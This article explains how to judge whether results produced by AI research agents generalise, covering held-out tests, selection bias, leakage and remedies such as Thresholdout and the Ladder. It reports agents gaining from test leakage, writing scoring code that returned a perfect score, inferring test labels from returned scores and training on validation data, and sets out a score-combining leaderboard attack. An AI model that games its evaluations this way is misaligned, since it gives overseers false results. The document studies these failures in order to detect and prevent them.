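# Held-out tests and leakage audits: judging whether an AI-produced result generalises

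## What does it mean for an AI-produced result to generalise?

In machine learning, a result generalises if it holds on cases that played no part in producing it. A spam filter may sort 95% of last month's email correctly because its makers adjusted it to that email. Whether it generalises depends on how well it sorts next month's email.

Researchers have always had to ask whether their own results generalise, and they now have to ask the same about results produced by AI agents. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps without a person directing each one. A research agent does this to look for better methods. Its candidate method is whatever it proposes as an improvement, which may be a program, a training recipe, a model or a procedure. The candidate comes with a score, usually the best one the agent obtained. That score was measured on particular data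 and a particular machine, but readers mostly care about how the method performs on other data and other machines.

### One search loop from start to finish

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a working environment for a research agent that is small enough to describe completely. The agent trains a small language model on a single graphics processor, and three files matter. The first, which nobody edits, prepares the data and contains the evaluator, which is the code, data and settings that turn a candidate method into a score. The second is the training script, which holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions that a human writes for the agent.

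In each round, the agent reads the instructions and the current script, then makes an edit, such as changing the model's size or the number of examples it processes at a time. It trains the model for exactly five minutes. The evaluator then computes validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next round from the edited script; otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve rounds an hour, or a hundred in a night.

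A search loop is a cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, reading the score and deciding what to try next. Using the loop to improve one chosen score is hill-climbing. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), written for *Fortune*, describes a two-day run in which an agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

Here, "helped" means that each change improved a number on one body of text, after a short training run, on one kind of machine. Karpathy points out that because the time budget is fixed, the loop finds the best model for the user's own hardware, and results from different hardware are not comparable.

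### Three kinds of data

Training data are the data the model learns from. The agent can inspect, reweight, clean and train on them any number of times.

The validation set is data used only to choose among candidates during the search. The agent sees the candidates' scores on this data but should not train on it. Nobody should report the chosen candidate's validation score as an estimate of how well it will do elsewhere, because the agent chose it for scoring well on those items.

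A held-out test consists of data or tasks that had no influence on the search, and researchers score the candidate on it only once the candidate is final. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a textbook workflow in which researchers use the test set once, but notes that in practice they reuse the same benchmarks for years. Karpathy's loop has one metric, the validation score, so anyone who wants a held-out result has to add the test themselves.

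Whether data count as held out depends on how people and agents used them, not on the file's name. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that run whole research projects, from hypothesis to written paper. Neither system trained on the test data, but both used test scores to choose which experiments to report. They favoured experiments with good test scores even where the training or validation results were weak, so the test set was serving as a validation set.

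*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of generalisation. The system it describes rewrites the code of a research agent and keeps a rewrite if the agent's solutions then score better on private data. The agent never sees these data, but they determine which rewrites are kept, so the paper calls a gain on them only "first-order" generalisation. It reserves "second-order" for gains on four outside benchmarks that never affected the selection.

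### The generalisation gap

The usual way to put a number on the problem starts from risk, which is average loss, where loss is a penalty for each wrong or poor answer. Write h for the candidate, x for an input, y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss. Then

true risk: R(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) over fresh cases from the source

measured risk: R̂(h) = the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over the items in the validation set

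generalisation gap = R(h) − R̂(h)

For a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is then the error rate. A classifier with 78% validation accuracy has a measured risk of 0.22. If its accuracy on fresh cases is 70%, its true risk is 0.30 and the gap between the two is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A positive gap means the reported score overstates how well the method performs on fresh cases.

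Nobody can compute the true risk exactly, because that would require every case the source could ever produce. A held-out test estimates it, and a larger test gives a more precise estimate. At 70% accuracy, a test of 1,000 items has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 8 points would be clear. With 50 items, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the same gap could easily go unnoticed.

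The formula defines true risk over fresh cases from one source, so a gap of zero is no evidence about how the result performs on cases from any other.

### Five claims in one phrase

People say "it generalises" and mean at least five different things. From weakest to strongest, with an example of each:

1. It works on new samples from the same source. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions for a task, and checked the rewrites on 600 items of that task which the search had never used.
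2. It works on a new dataset. At the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took two ideas that agents had found on chat data and applied them to maths and coding data. One worked on both, the other only on maths.
3. It works in a new task format. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce failures such as deception on public benchmarks, and that the best of these also worked in Petri, a tool that simulates hostile conversations of many turns.
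4. It works on another or larger model. Karpathy applied the 20 changes from the two-day run to a larger language model and, by Kahn's account, it trained 11% faster.
5. It works in real use. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, Sonnet 4.0, with the company's own training infrastructure, and gained half a point, which was within the noise.

Good evidence for the strongest claim, that a result holds in real use, is rare. Even in the last example, the half point came from a held-out evaluation that involved no users. Anthropic likewise concedes that evaluations such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

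This order is rough, because a training trick could carry over to a larger model and still fail on a different kind of text. Gains also don't always shrink as the test moves further from the search. Some of the largest gains that Srikanth and colleagues measured were on weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used for selection. A gain that holds on one larger model may also not hold at the next size up. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, and found that even the best alternatives lost much of their advantage over the standard one, AdamW, as models grew, with the speed-up falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

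### Four ways to gain eight points

Suppose an agent reports that it has raised a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 78%. The classifier marks customer-support tickets as urgent or not urgent, and the validation set has 200 tickets, so the reported gain is from 140 correct answers to 156. Each of the following would produce those 16 extra correct answers without any real improvement.

Selection bias is the upward error in a score that someone reports because it was the highest of many. Suppose the agent tried 100 changes overnight, and each changed only which tickets came out right, leaving true accuracy at 70%. On 200 tickets, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the best of 100 independent tries scores on average about 2.5 standard errors, or 8 points, above the true value. Real versions of one program share many of their mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller than this, but it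 can still be large. In Hu and Tang's main study, loops that kept whatever scored better ended with a selection score 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

Leakage is any route other than legitimate learning by which information about the test answers reaches the candidate. For example, exporting some tickets twice might have left copies of 53 of the 200 validation tickets in the training data. If the agent adds a step that looks for a matching training ticket and returns its label, the new classifier gets all 53 right, 16 more than the old one. Duplicates are only one of many routes. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, found that their research agent had beaten the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks. They audited the 11 by hand and judged only 6 of them clean. The others had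 benefited from test leakage, contamination (test items or answers in a model's training data) or similar shortcuts.

A faulty evaluator computes the wrong number. Suppose the new classifier returns a blank for 20 tickets that the old one got wrong, and the scoring code skips blanks. The new classifier still has 140 right answers, but the code divides by 180 instead of 200 and reports 78% instead of 70%.

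Hambardzumyan and colleagues document a worse case, in which an agent wrote its own evaluation code for a competition task. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called a tie. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. The search process therefore ranked an unremarkable model as the best candidate. In a loop that relies on such scores, no later candidate could replace it, because none could beat a perfect score.

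With a weak baseline, the 78% is real but the comparison is unfair. The 70% came from an old classifier that nobody had tuned, and an afternoon spent adjusting its settings would have raised it to 78% too, so the agent has shown only that tuning helps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* traced many published speed-ups to this problem. Most of the advantage disappeared once the standard optimiser was tuned as thoroughly as its competitors. Researchers can avoid this with a frozen baseline, a comparison method whose code, tuning and score they fix before the search begins, though tuning it fairly takes some work.

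A simple held-out test catches only one of these. If 1,000 fresh tickets from the same export are scored with the same code, the lucky classifier falls to about 70%. The one that looks up duplicates scores about 78% again, because the new tickets include duplicates too. The one that leaves blanks and the one with the untuned rival also score about 78% again. To catch those, someone has to examine the data, the scoring code and the baseline.

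### Why agents sharpen an old problem

All four errors are older than research agents, and human researchers make them regularly. Agents differ first in the number of attempts they make, and each attempt is another chance to get a good score by luck. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) report three main runs totalling 1,197 trials. Of these, 45 improved on the best score so far, 592 ran properly without improving on it, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. No human chose a proposal, edited a recipe or repaired a failed trial during the search.

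Agents also respond to every score. In Ning and colleagues' system, each session starts from a record of earlier hypotheses, edits, scores and failures. Over 200 trials on one task, agents with this record improved the starting recipe by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents without it. But the record also carries information about the validation set into each new proposal, so an agent can fit chance features of that set without ever seeing an item from it. This is called adaptive overfitting. How quickly it happens depends on the size of the set and how much each score reveals. It may well be slower than feared, since Bertran and colleagues note that heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative.

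Few people read the code behind a result. Karpathy restricts the agent to one file partly so that a person can review its changes, and the entire model and training process total 630 lines. Most projects are far larger, and readers usually get only a paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-run research projects contained methodological flaws. It was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

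The makers of autonomous research systems often don't release everything an outsider would need to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these systems. The code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or execution traces were public for only 38%.

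## How quickly does repeated testing wear out a test set?

Selection bias would inflate an agent's best score even if the agent ignored every score until the end of its search. The amount of inflation depends on how many candidates there are, how similar they are, and how large the test set is. If the agent also learns from the scores during the search, the error can be far larger.

### The best of 150

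If the earlier case of 100 overnight changes to a ticket classifier had instead involved 150 methods, all with a true accuracy of 70% and with unrelated mistakes, the standard error of each score on 200 items would still be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring method would typically appear 8 to 9 points more accurate than it is.

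Testing more candidates inflates the best score further, but slowly. On a 200-item test set, the best of 1,000 candidates would look about 10.5 points too good, and the best of 10,000 about 12.5. The size of the test set matters more. With 20,000 items, the best of 150 candidates would look less than one point too good.

The selection error is smaller when the candidate methods are similar. If two programs get mostly the same items right, a lucky draw of items raises both scores, and luck shared by all candidates does not affect which one wins. When the right-or-wrong records of any two methods have correlation ρ, the selection error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, two classifiers were both right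 or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the 200-item example, 85% agreement means a correlation of about 0.64 and cuts the selection error to about 5 points. At 98% agreement, which is plausible if each candidate is a small edit of the last, the error is about 2 points.

### Why a long list is harmless if it is fixed first

The calculation above needs equally good methods and a bell curve. A more general guarantee starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent items can stray from its expected value. For one method h, chosen before anyone draws the n test items, and a loss between 0 and 1:

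Pr( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

The probability that at least one of k methods fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failure. This is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the methods resemble each other.

Pr( any of the k scores is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

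The number of methods appears in the error bound only inside a logarithm, so testing many more methods widens the bound only slightly. With 10,000 test items, there is at least a 95% chance that the scores of 150 methods are all within 2.1 percentage points of their true values. For a million methods, the margin is 3.0 points.

Even this is pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images and an error of one percentage point, it covers only about 550 classifiers. Mania and colleagues computed the probabilities exactly for classifiers with 75.6% accuracy, whose scores vary less, and found that the same test set could evaluate 257,397 of them within that error.

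### When each attempt depends on earlier scores

All of this requires the list of methods to exist before the test items do. In a search loop, the agent writes its second candidate after reading the score of the first, and that score depends on which items happen to be in the test set. With different items, the agent would have seen different scores and would probably be testing a different program by the 150th round. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a method chosen by looking at the same items it is tested on.

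Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give a deliberately silly example. A researcher collects the names of 20 random people, then proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but it would have failed if the researcher had proposed it beforehand and tested it on 20 new people.

The union bound becomes valid again if it covers every candidate the agent could have reached under any sequence of scores. On n items, an accuracy score can take n + 1 values, so there is one possible first candidate, and there are up to n + 1 possible second candidates, (n + 1)² possible third candidates and (n + 1)^(k−1) possible k-th candidates. Replacing k with that count in the formula turns the logarithm into roughly k·ln(n), which grows in proportion to the number of attempts instead of its logarithm. With 10,000 items and 150 attempts,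 the bound on the error rises from 2.1 points to about 26.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the number of data items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the questions are fixed in advance. It grows in direct proportion to the number of questions if they are adaptive, meaning that they depend on earlier answers, and the analyst receives exact averages.

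### An attack that combines scores

A bound of 26 points only says that the error cannot be worse than that. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that somebody can produce errors that grow at this rate without any skill at the task. Their setting was a machine learning competition of the kind that the company Kaggle hosts, where participants submit lists of predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The attacker does the following:

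1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Read the score of each list.
3. Discard every list with an error rate above 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

With 200 items and 150 random lists, each list is right about half the time, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The 80 or so lists that remain after step 3 average just under 53%, so each is a very weak clue to every label. A majority vote combines these clues into a stronger one, and the combined list scores about 68%. On fresh items it scores 50%, because it consists entirely of coin flips.

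Reporting the best single list would have given about 59%, so one final submission that uses the earlier scores doubles the false gain. Only that last list was adaptive, since the first 150 were random and could have been written in advance.

The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of queries and n is the number of test items. Quadrupling the queries therefore doubles the gain, and keeping it constant requires increasing the number of test items in proportion to the number of queries. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this did not prevent the attack, which works even when scores are off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

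An analyst can do something similar by accident, since keeping the features that scored well and merging them into one model is ordinary practice and close to steps 3 and 4. Dwork and colleagues point out that Kaggle's final rankings, which use a separate test set, often reveal substantial overfitting to the public test set. AI agents may also work out how to do this deliberately, and some agents at Anthropic have inferred test labels from returned scores.

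Repeated testing wears out a test set fastest when the task has only two labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of queries needed for a given false gain in accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. They then attacked ImageNet, starting from a good classifier and choosing only between the two labels it ranked highest for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries, which would be enough to change a ranking but took far more effort than an honest researcher would make by accident.

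### Thresholdout

One family of remedies puts a program between the analyst and the test data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs Thresholdout. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through the program. Before the search, whoever runs it sets a threshold T, an amount of noise and a budget B. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout then does this:

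1. Compute the average on the training data and the average on the held-out data.
2. Add a little random noise to T, and compare the difference between the two averages with the result.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
4. If it is larger, return the held-out average plus fresh random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Once the budget is gone, answer nothing more.

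Say T is 4 points. If a classifier scores 74% on the training data and 72% on the held-out data, the answer would normally be 74%. If a second classifier scores 85% and 71%, the answer would be near 71%, and getting it would use one unit of budget.

In the first case the analyst receives a number already available from the training data, and learns only that the held-out data gives roughly the same one. In the second case the noise blurs what the analyst learns. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. The technique ensures that replacing one record hardly changes the probability of any answer. If no single test item visibly affects the answers, the analyst can't tune a method to the quirks of those items. The resulting guarantee is almost as good as one from held-out data drawn after the analyst had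 made every choice.

The required sample size then depends on the total number of queries only through its logarithm. Only queries whose results differ between the training and held-out data use up the budget, so analysts who rarely overfit their training data can keep running queries for a very long time.

Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and split them into equal training and held-out halves. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted the label by a majority vote among them. No classifier can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data of this kind. With an ordinary reused holdout, the analyst's classifier had a reported accuracy of over 63% on both halves,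 averaged over 100 runs, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed a problem.

The same analyst then used Thresholdout, with T set to 4 points. This time the procedure did not overfit the held-out half, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, which allowed an accuracy of about 61% at best. The analyst still found a good classifier, so in this case Thresholdout did not hide the real effect along with the false ones.

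These experiments used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. To give 150 adaptive answers, each within 10 percentage points of the truth, with a budget of 10 disagreements and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires a holdout of about 14 million items. If the 150 methods were fixed in advance, about 435 items would be enough, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The experiments are evidence that Thresholdout can work with holdouts of realistic size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will at those sizes.

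### The Ladder

Another remedy, from Nakkiran and Błasiok, is to add no noise and tell the analyst only whether a hypothesis passed its test on the held-out data. If the analyst stops at the first pass, choosing hypotheses adaptively requires no more data than fixing them in advance. Every answer before that point was "fail", so the whole sequence of hypotheses could have been written down beforehand, and the ordinary union bound applies. An analyst who continues after a pass needs more data, because the bound must cover more possible sequences of answers.

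A search loop continues after every improvement, and the agent usually has a use for its score too. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for this. The host of the test fixes a step size η and records the lowest error published so far. If a submission's error beats that record by more than η, the host rounds the error to the nearest multiple of η and publishes the result as the new record. Otherwise the host publishes the old record again. With a step of 1 point and a record of 30%, submissions with 29.5% and 45% error both get the answer "30%", while one with 28.4% gets "28%".

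The proof again works by counting possible histories. Errors lie between 0 and 1 and each new record is lower by at least about η, so there can be only about 1/η records, however many submissions arrive. A list of the rounds in which the record fell, with the new values, is enough to reconstruct everything the participant saw. Because these lists are short, there are far fewer of them than sequences of exact scores, and Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over them gives an error of order (log k / n)^(1/3). The guarantee covers only the best score on the board, and the participant gets no estimate for a submission that failed to beat it.

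The table compares the rates, ignoring constant factors. The rate for noisy answers is the one Feldman and colleagues give for mechanisms based on differential privacy.

| What the analyst sees | Worst-case error after k attempts on n items | Extra test items needed to go from 100 to 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all methods fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | about 2 times as many |
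| Exact scores, attempts depend on earlier ones | √(k / n) | 100 times as many |
| Scores with added noise | k^(1/4) / √n | 10 times as many |
| Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | about 2 times as many |

The Ladder's last column looks better than it is because its starting point is higher. Halving the Ladder's error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the others. The theorem is again weak at practical sizes. For 150 submissions on 4,000 labels, with the most favourable step size, it guarantees only that the error is at most about 21 points.

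The mechanism did much better than that when Blum and Hardt tested it. They used a version that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two submissions. If the two differ on 10% of 4,000 labels, the required improvement is about half a percentage point. They adapted their attack to this version by combining only the submissions that had set a new record. The false gain was still about what you would get by picking the best of k random lists. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so random guesses rarely set records and the attacker has little to combine.

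They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few small swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest. The result is no evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting by real participants, because there was hardly any overfitting in this contest.

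The Ladder has a weakness if one participant can hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a guarantee that holds if the number of test items grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to agents that search in parallel and share their findings, if each has a separate record to beat. Giving all the agents one shared record avoids this problem.

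Recent work on agents uses the same counting argument. Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder's answer to a single bit, improved or not, and in a separate experiment passed on an agent's findings only through very short prompts. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) applies the argument to coding agents that update themselves whenever a change passes validation. Rejected changes leave the agent as it was, so limiting the number of accepted changes also limits the number of versions it can reach. Before the run starts, developers can use that limit and the loss they will tolerate to calculate how large the validation set must be.

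### What the guarantees cost

The simplest safe approach is to divide the test set into k pieces and use a new piece for each attempt. This is wasteful, since splitting 10,000 items among 150 attempts leaves 66 for each, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points at 70% accuracy. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that the guarantees for noise-based methods, which were meant to improve on splitting, often fail to beat it unless both the dataset and the number of attempts are large. At the sizes they tested, the best available bound for Thresholdout gave no useful guarantee.

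In a simulation by Rogers and colleagues, Thresholdout was more accurate than its proofs guarantee. With more than 5,000 records, it answered all 40,000 queries to within 10 points. They concluded that the proofs are too pessimistic because they must hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit. Their method, Guess and Check, accepts an estimate and a margin of error from any source, including Thresholdout, and checks both against a separate holdout. Guesses that pass reveal little about this holdout, so it is worn out mainly by guesses that fail. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat splitting the data when there were about 2,000 records or more.

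Small test sets have a problem that better proofs won't solve. The score-combining attack still works when scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is about 7 points on a test of 200 items. Noise or rounding coarse enough to stop the attack would also hide a real improvement of 3 points, the kind of gain most search loops are looking for. For a test of this size, it makes more sense to keep the items out of the search and score only one final candidate on them.

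*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, recommends that organisers of repeated benchmark challenges keep several test sets. After each round, that round's test set becomes a validation set, and the next round uses a test set that nobody has queried. Someone has to collect enough data in advance, but the method doesn't need added noise or a theorem about adaptivity.

Every bound in this section also assumes that the test items are independent draws from the same source as the cases the method will later be used on. If 200 support tickets come from 20 customers who each send ten nearly identical messages, the effective test size is closer to 20 than to 200, and the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 10 percentage points instead of 3.2. If next year's tickets concern a product that did not exist when the test was made, the guarantees of Thresholdout and the Ladder do not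 cover them.

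## Do research agents overfit their validation data in practice?

The worst-case bound for 150 adaptive attempts on 10,000 test items allows an error of about 26 points. Researchers who looked for errors of that size in ordinary machine learning have mostly not found them. The first evidence on AI agents is similar when the agents see only scores on a large validation set. Experiments under other conditions have found very large gaps.

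### The puzzle of the reused benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. They copied the original collection procedures as closely as they could. People had been tuning classifiers against the old test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

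Adaptive overfitting probably doesn't explain that result, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. If the later classifiers had owed their lead to quirks of the old images, the lead would have shrunk on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder to classify. As a check, they drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily paid labellers had recognised the category. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. They could not rule out that reuse of the original test set had also contributed a roughly equal drop for every classifier, because an equal drop would not change the ranking.

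*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits the test items at random into a public set for the leaderboard and a private set for the final ranking. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the scores on the two sets agreed closely. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, they differed by at most about one point. The largest competition had 35,000 submissions, but it also had about 250,000 public test items, far more than most agents have for validation.

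Five competitions had larger differences. One had a flawed split, three had a public or private test set of about 200 items or fewer, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 items for a test set that many people will reuse.

This robustness has several possible explanations. Competing classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces selection error. Recht and colleagues add that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they mostly build on results that beat the record. They also point out that standard training methods can produce only a limited range of models, and perhaps few of those fit the quirks of a particular test set. But all this evidence comes from human researchers, who make fewer attempts than agents do.

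### A strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested a related explanation on agents, which is that successful strategies are usually short. A strategy that can be stated in a line or two has little room for information about individual validation items.

The language model Claude Opus fills all three roles in their experiment. The explorer runs a search loop like Karpathy's for up to several hundred rounds. Each time it sets a new best score, the compressor reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reproducer then writes its own program from only this description and the training data. Its workspace doesn't contain the explorer's code or the validation data, so the separation doesn't depend on the reproducer obeying an instruction.

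One of the 64-token descriptions, for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, lists a small pretrained language model, an optimiser, a learning rate, a batch size and little else.

The statistical argument extends the union bound. Let M be the set of all descriptions that the compressor could write, fixed before anyone sees the validation data, and let |M| be their number. With the reproducer's random choices also fixed, each description leads to one candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these candidates then satisfies

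|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

This is the earlier formula with the number of possible descriptions in place of the number of methods. The number of scores the explorer read doesn't appear in it, because the validation data can influence the reproducer only through the description.

The bound is a weak guarantee and is less informative than the experiment. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, it comes to about 20 points. It counts every string of 32 tokens as a possible description, including gibberish, although the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. It also covers only the reproducer's candidate. If that candidate does as well as the explorer's, this is evidence that overfitting didn't inflate the explorer's score, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

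The study covered eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film reviews, two image classification benchmarks, and data for an image generator, a language model and a model of human preferences. The validation sets had at least 5,000 items. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight datasets. Using 32-token descriptions, the reproducers matched 38 of 41 record-setting candidates to within 5%. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and allowing 64 tokens did not reduce the number of failures.

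A 5% margin is generous where scores are already high. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank description reached 91% accuracy and searches in a companion experiment ended at about 94%, so a blank description would probably have passed too. The gene-expression task is better evidence, because reproducers with a blank description reached about 62% there, while the searches reached about 75%.

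### One bit per attempt

In the companion experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the Ladder that returns no score. After each attempt, the explorer learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far.

Everything it knows about the validation data is then a list of yeses and noes. The first answer is always yes, since there is no earlier model to beat. The model that makes the j-th improvement therefore depends on the validation data only through the rounds in which the improvements happened. With at most T attempts, the number of possible histories up to that improvement is

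N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Putting N_j in place of the number of methods gives the margin of error for that model:

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

where δ_j is the share of the permitted risk that goes to the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, and divided a 5% risk equally among the seven. With 5,000 validation items, the first improvement has one possible history and a margin of about 2.4 points. The seventh has about 14 million possible histories, but they count only through their logarithm, so the margin is still only 4.7 points. If the explorer saw exact scores, the same counting argument would give a margin of more than 20 points after 50 attempts.

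The researcher has to fix both limits before the run. Choosing them afterwards, to suit the history that actually occurred, invalidates the guarantee.

For classification accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the margins to 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five datasets where it applies. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margin in all five cases. In some runs, a late model's interval lay entirely above an early one's, which shows that the agent made real progress.

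On all eight datasets, explorers restricted to one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. Most of the useful choices were apparently between quite different strategies, so knowing which one did better was enough.

Neither experiment accounts for what the language model already knew. Most of these datasets are old and public, so Claude may have learned something about the validation items during training. Bertran and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this mattered much, such as the explorers' gradual progress, but they acknowledge that a fresh dataset would be a better test.

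### When agents can open the validation files

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues encouraged it. They put the validation items and their labels in the explorer's workspace and made validation performance its sole objective. They also reduced the size of the validation set on five of the eight tasks. On CIFAR-10, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and deliberately made 10% of the labels wrong.

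Out of 102 record-setting candidates, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than their held-out score. The 10% is relative, so a validation score of 78% against a held-out score of 70% would count. On every task, the agents used the crude method of training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, while others mixed it into the training data.

The short-strategy explanation predicts that gains from training on the validation data will disappear in reproduction, because the reproducer doesn't have that data. Bertran and colleagues tried to reproduce all 102 candidates from 128-token descriptions. They flagged a candidate when the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test correctly flagged all 38 overfitted candidates (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

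The check could be useful when no held-out data are left, because it compares two validation scores. However, it requires a second training run for every candidate. Its perfect sensitivity was also measured on cases that were easy to detect, since all these agents had trained on the answers. A false gain of two points from ordinary tuning would not reach the 5% threshold.

### Large gaps on small sets of examples

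The stress test was designed to produce overfitting, but *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps that appeared without any attempt to cause them. In its benchmark, a coding agent, the builder, constructs or improves another agent to meet a written requirement. The builder can test its work on a few example cases. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on cases the builder has never seen.

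In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder starts from nothing with two example cases, and the result is then scored on six held-out cases. Across 50 such runs with five language models, 11 finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

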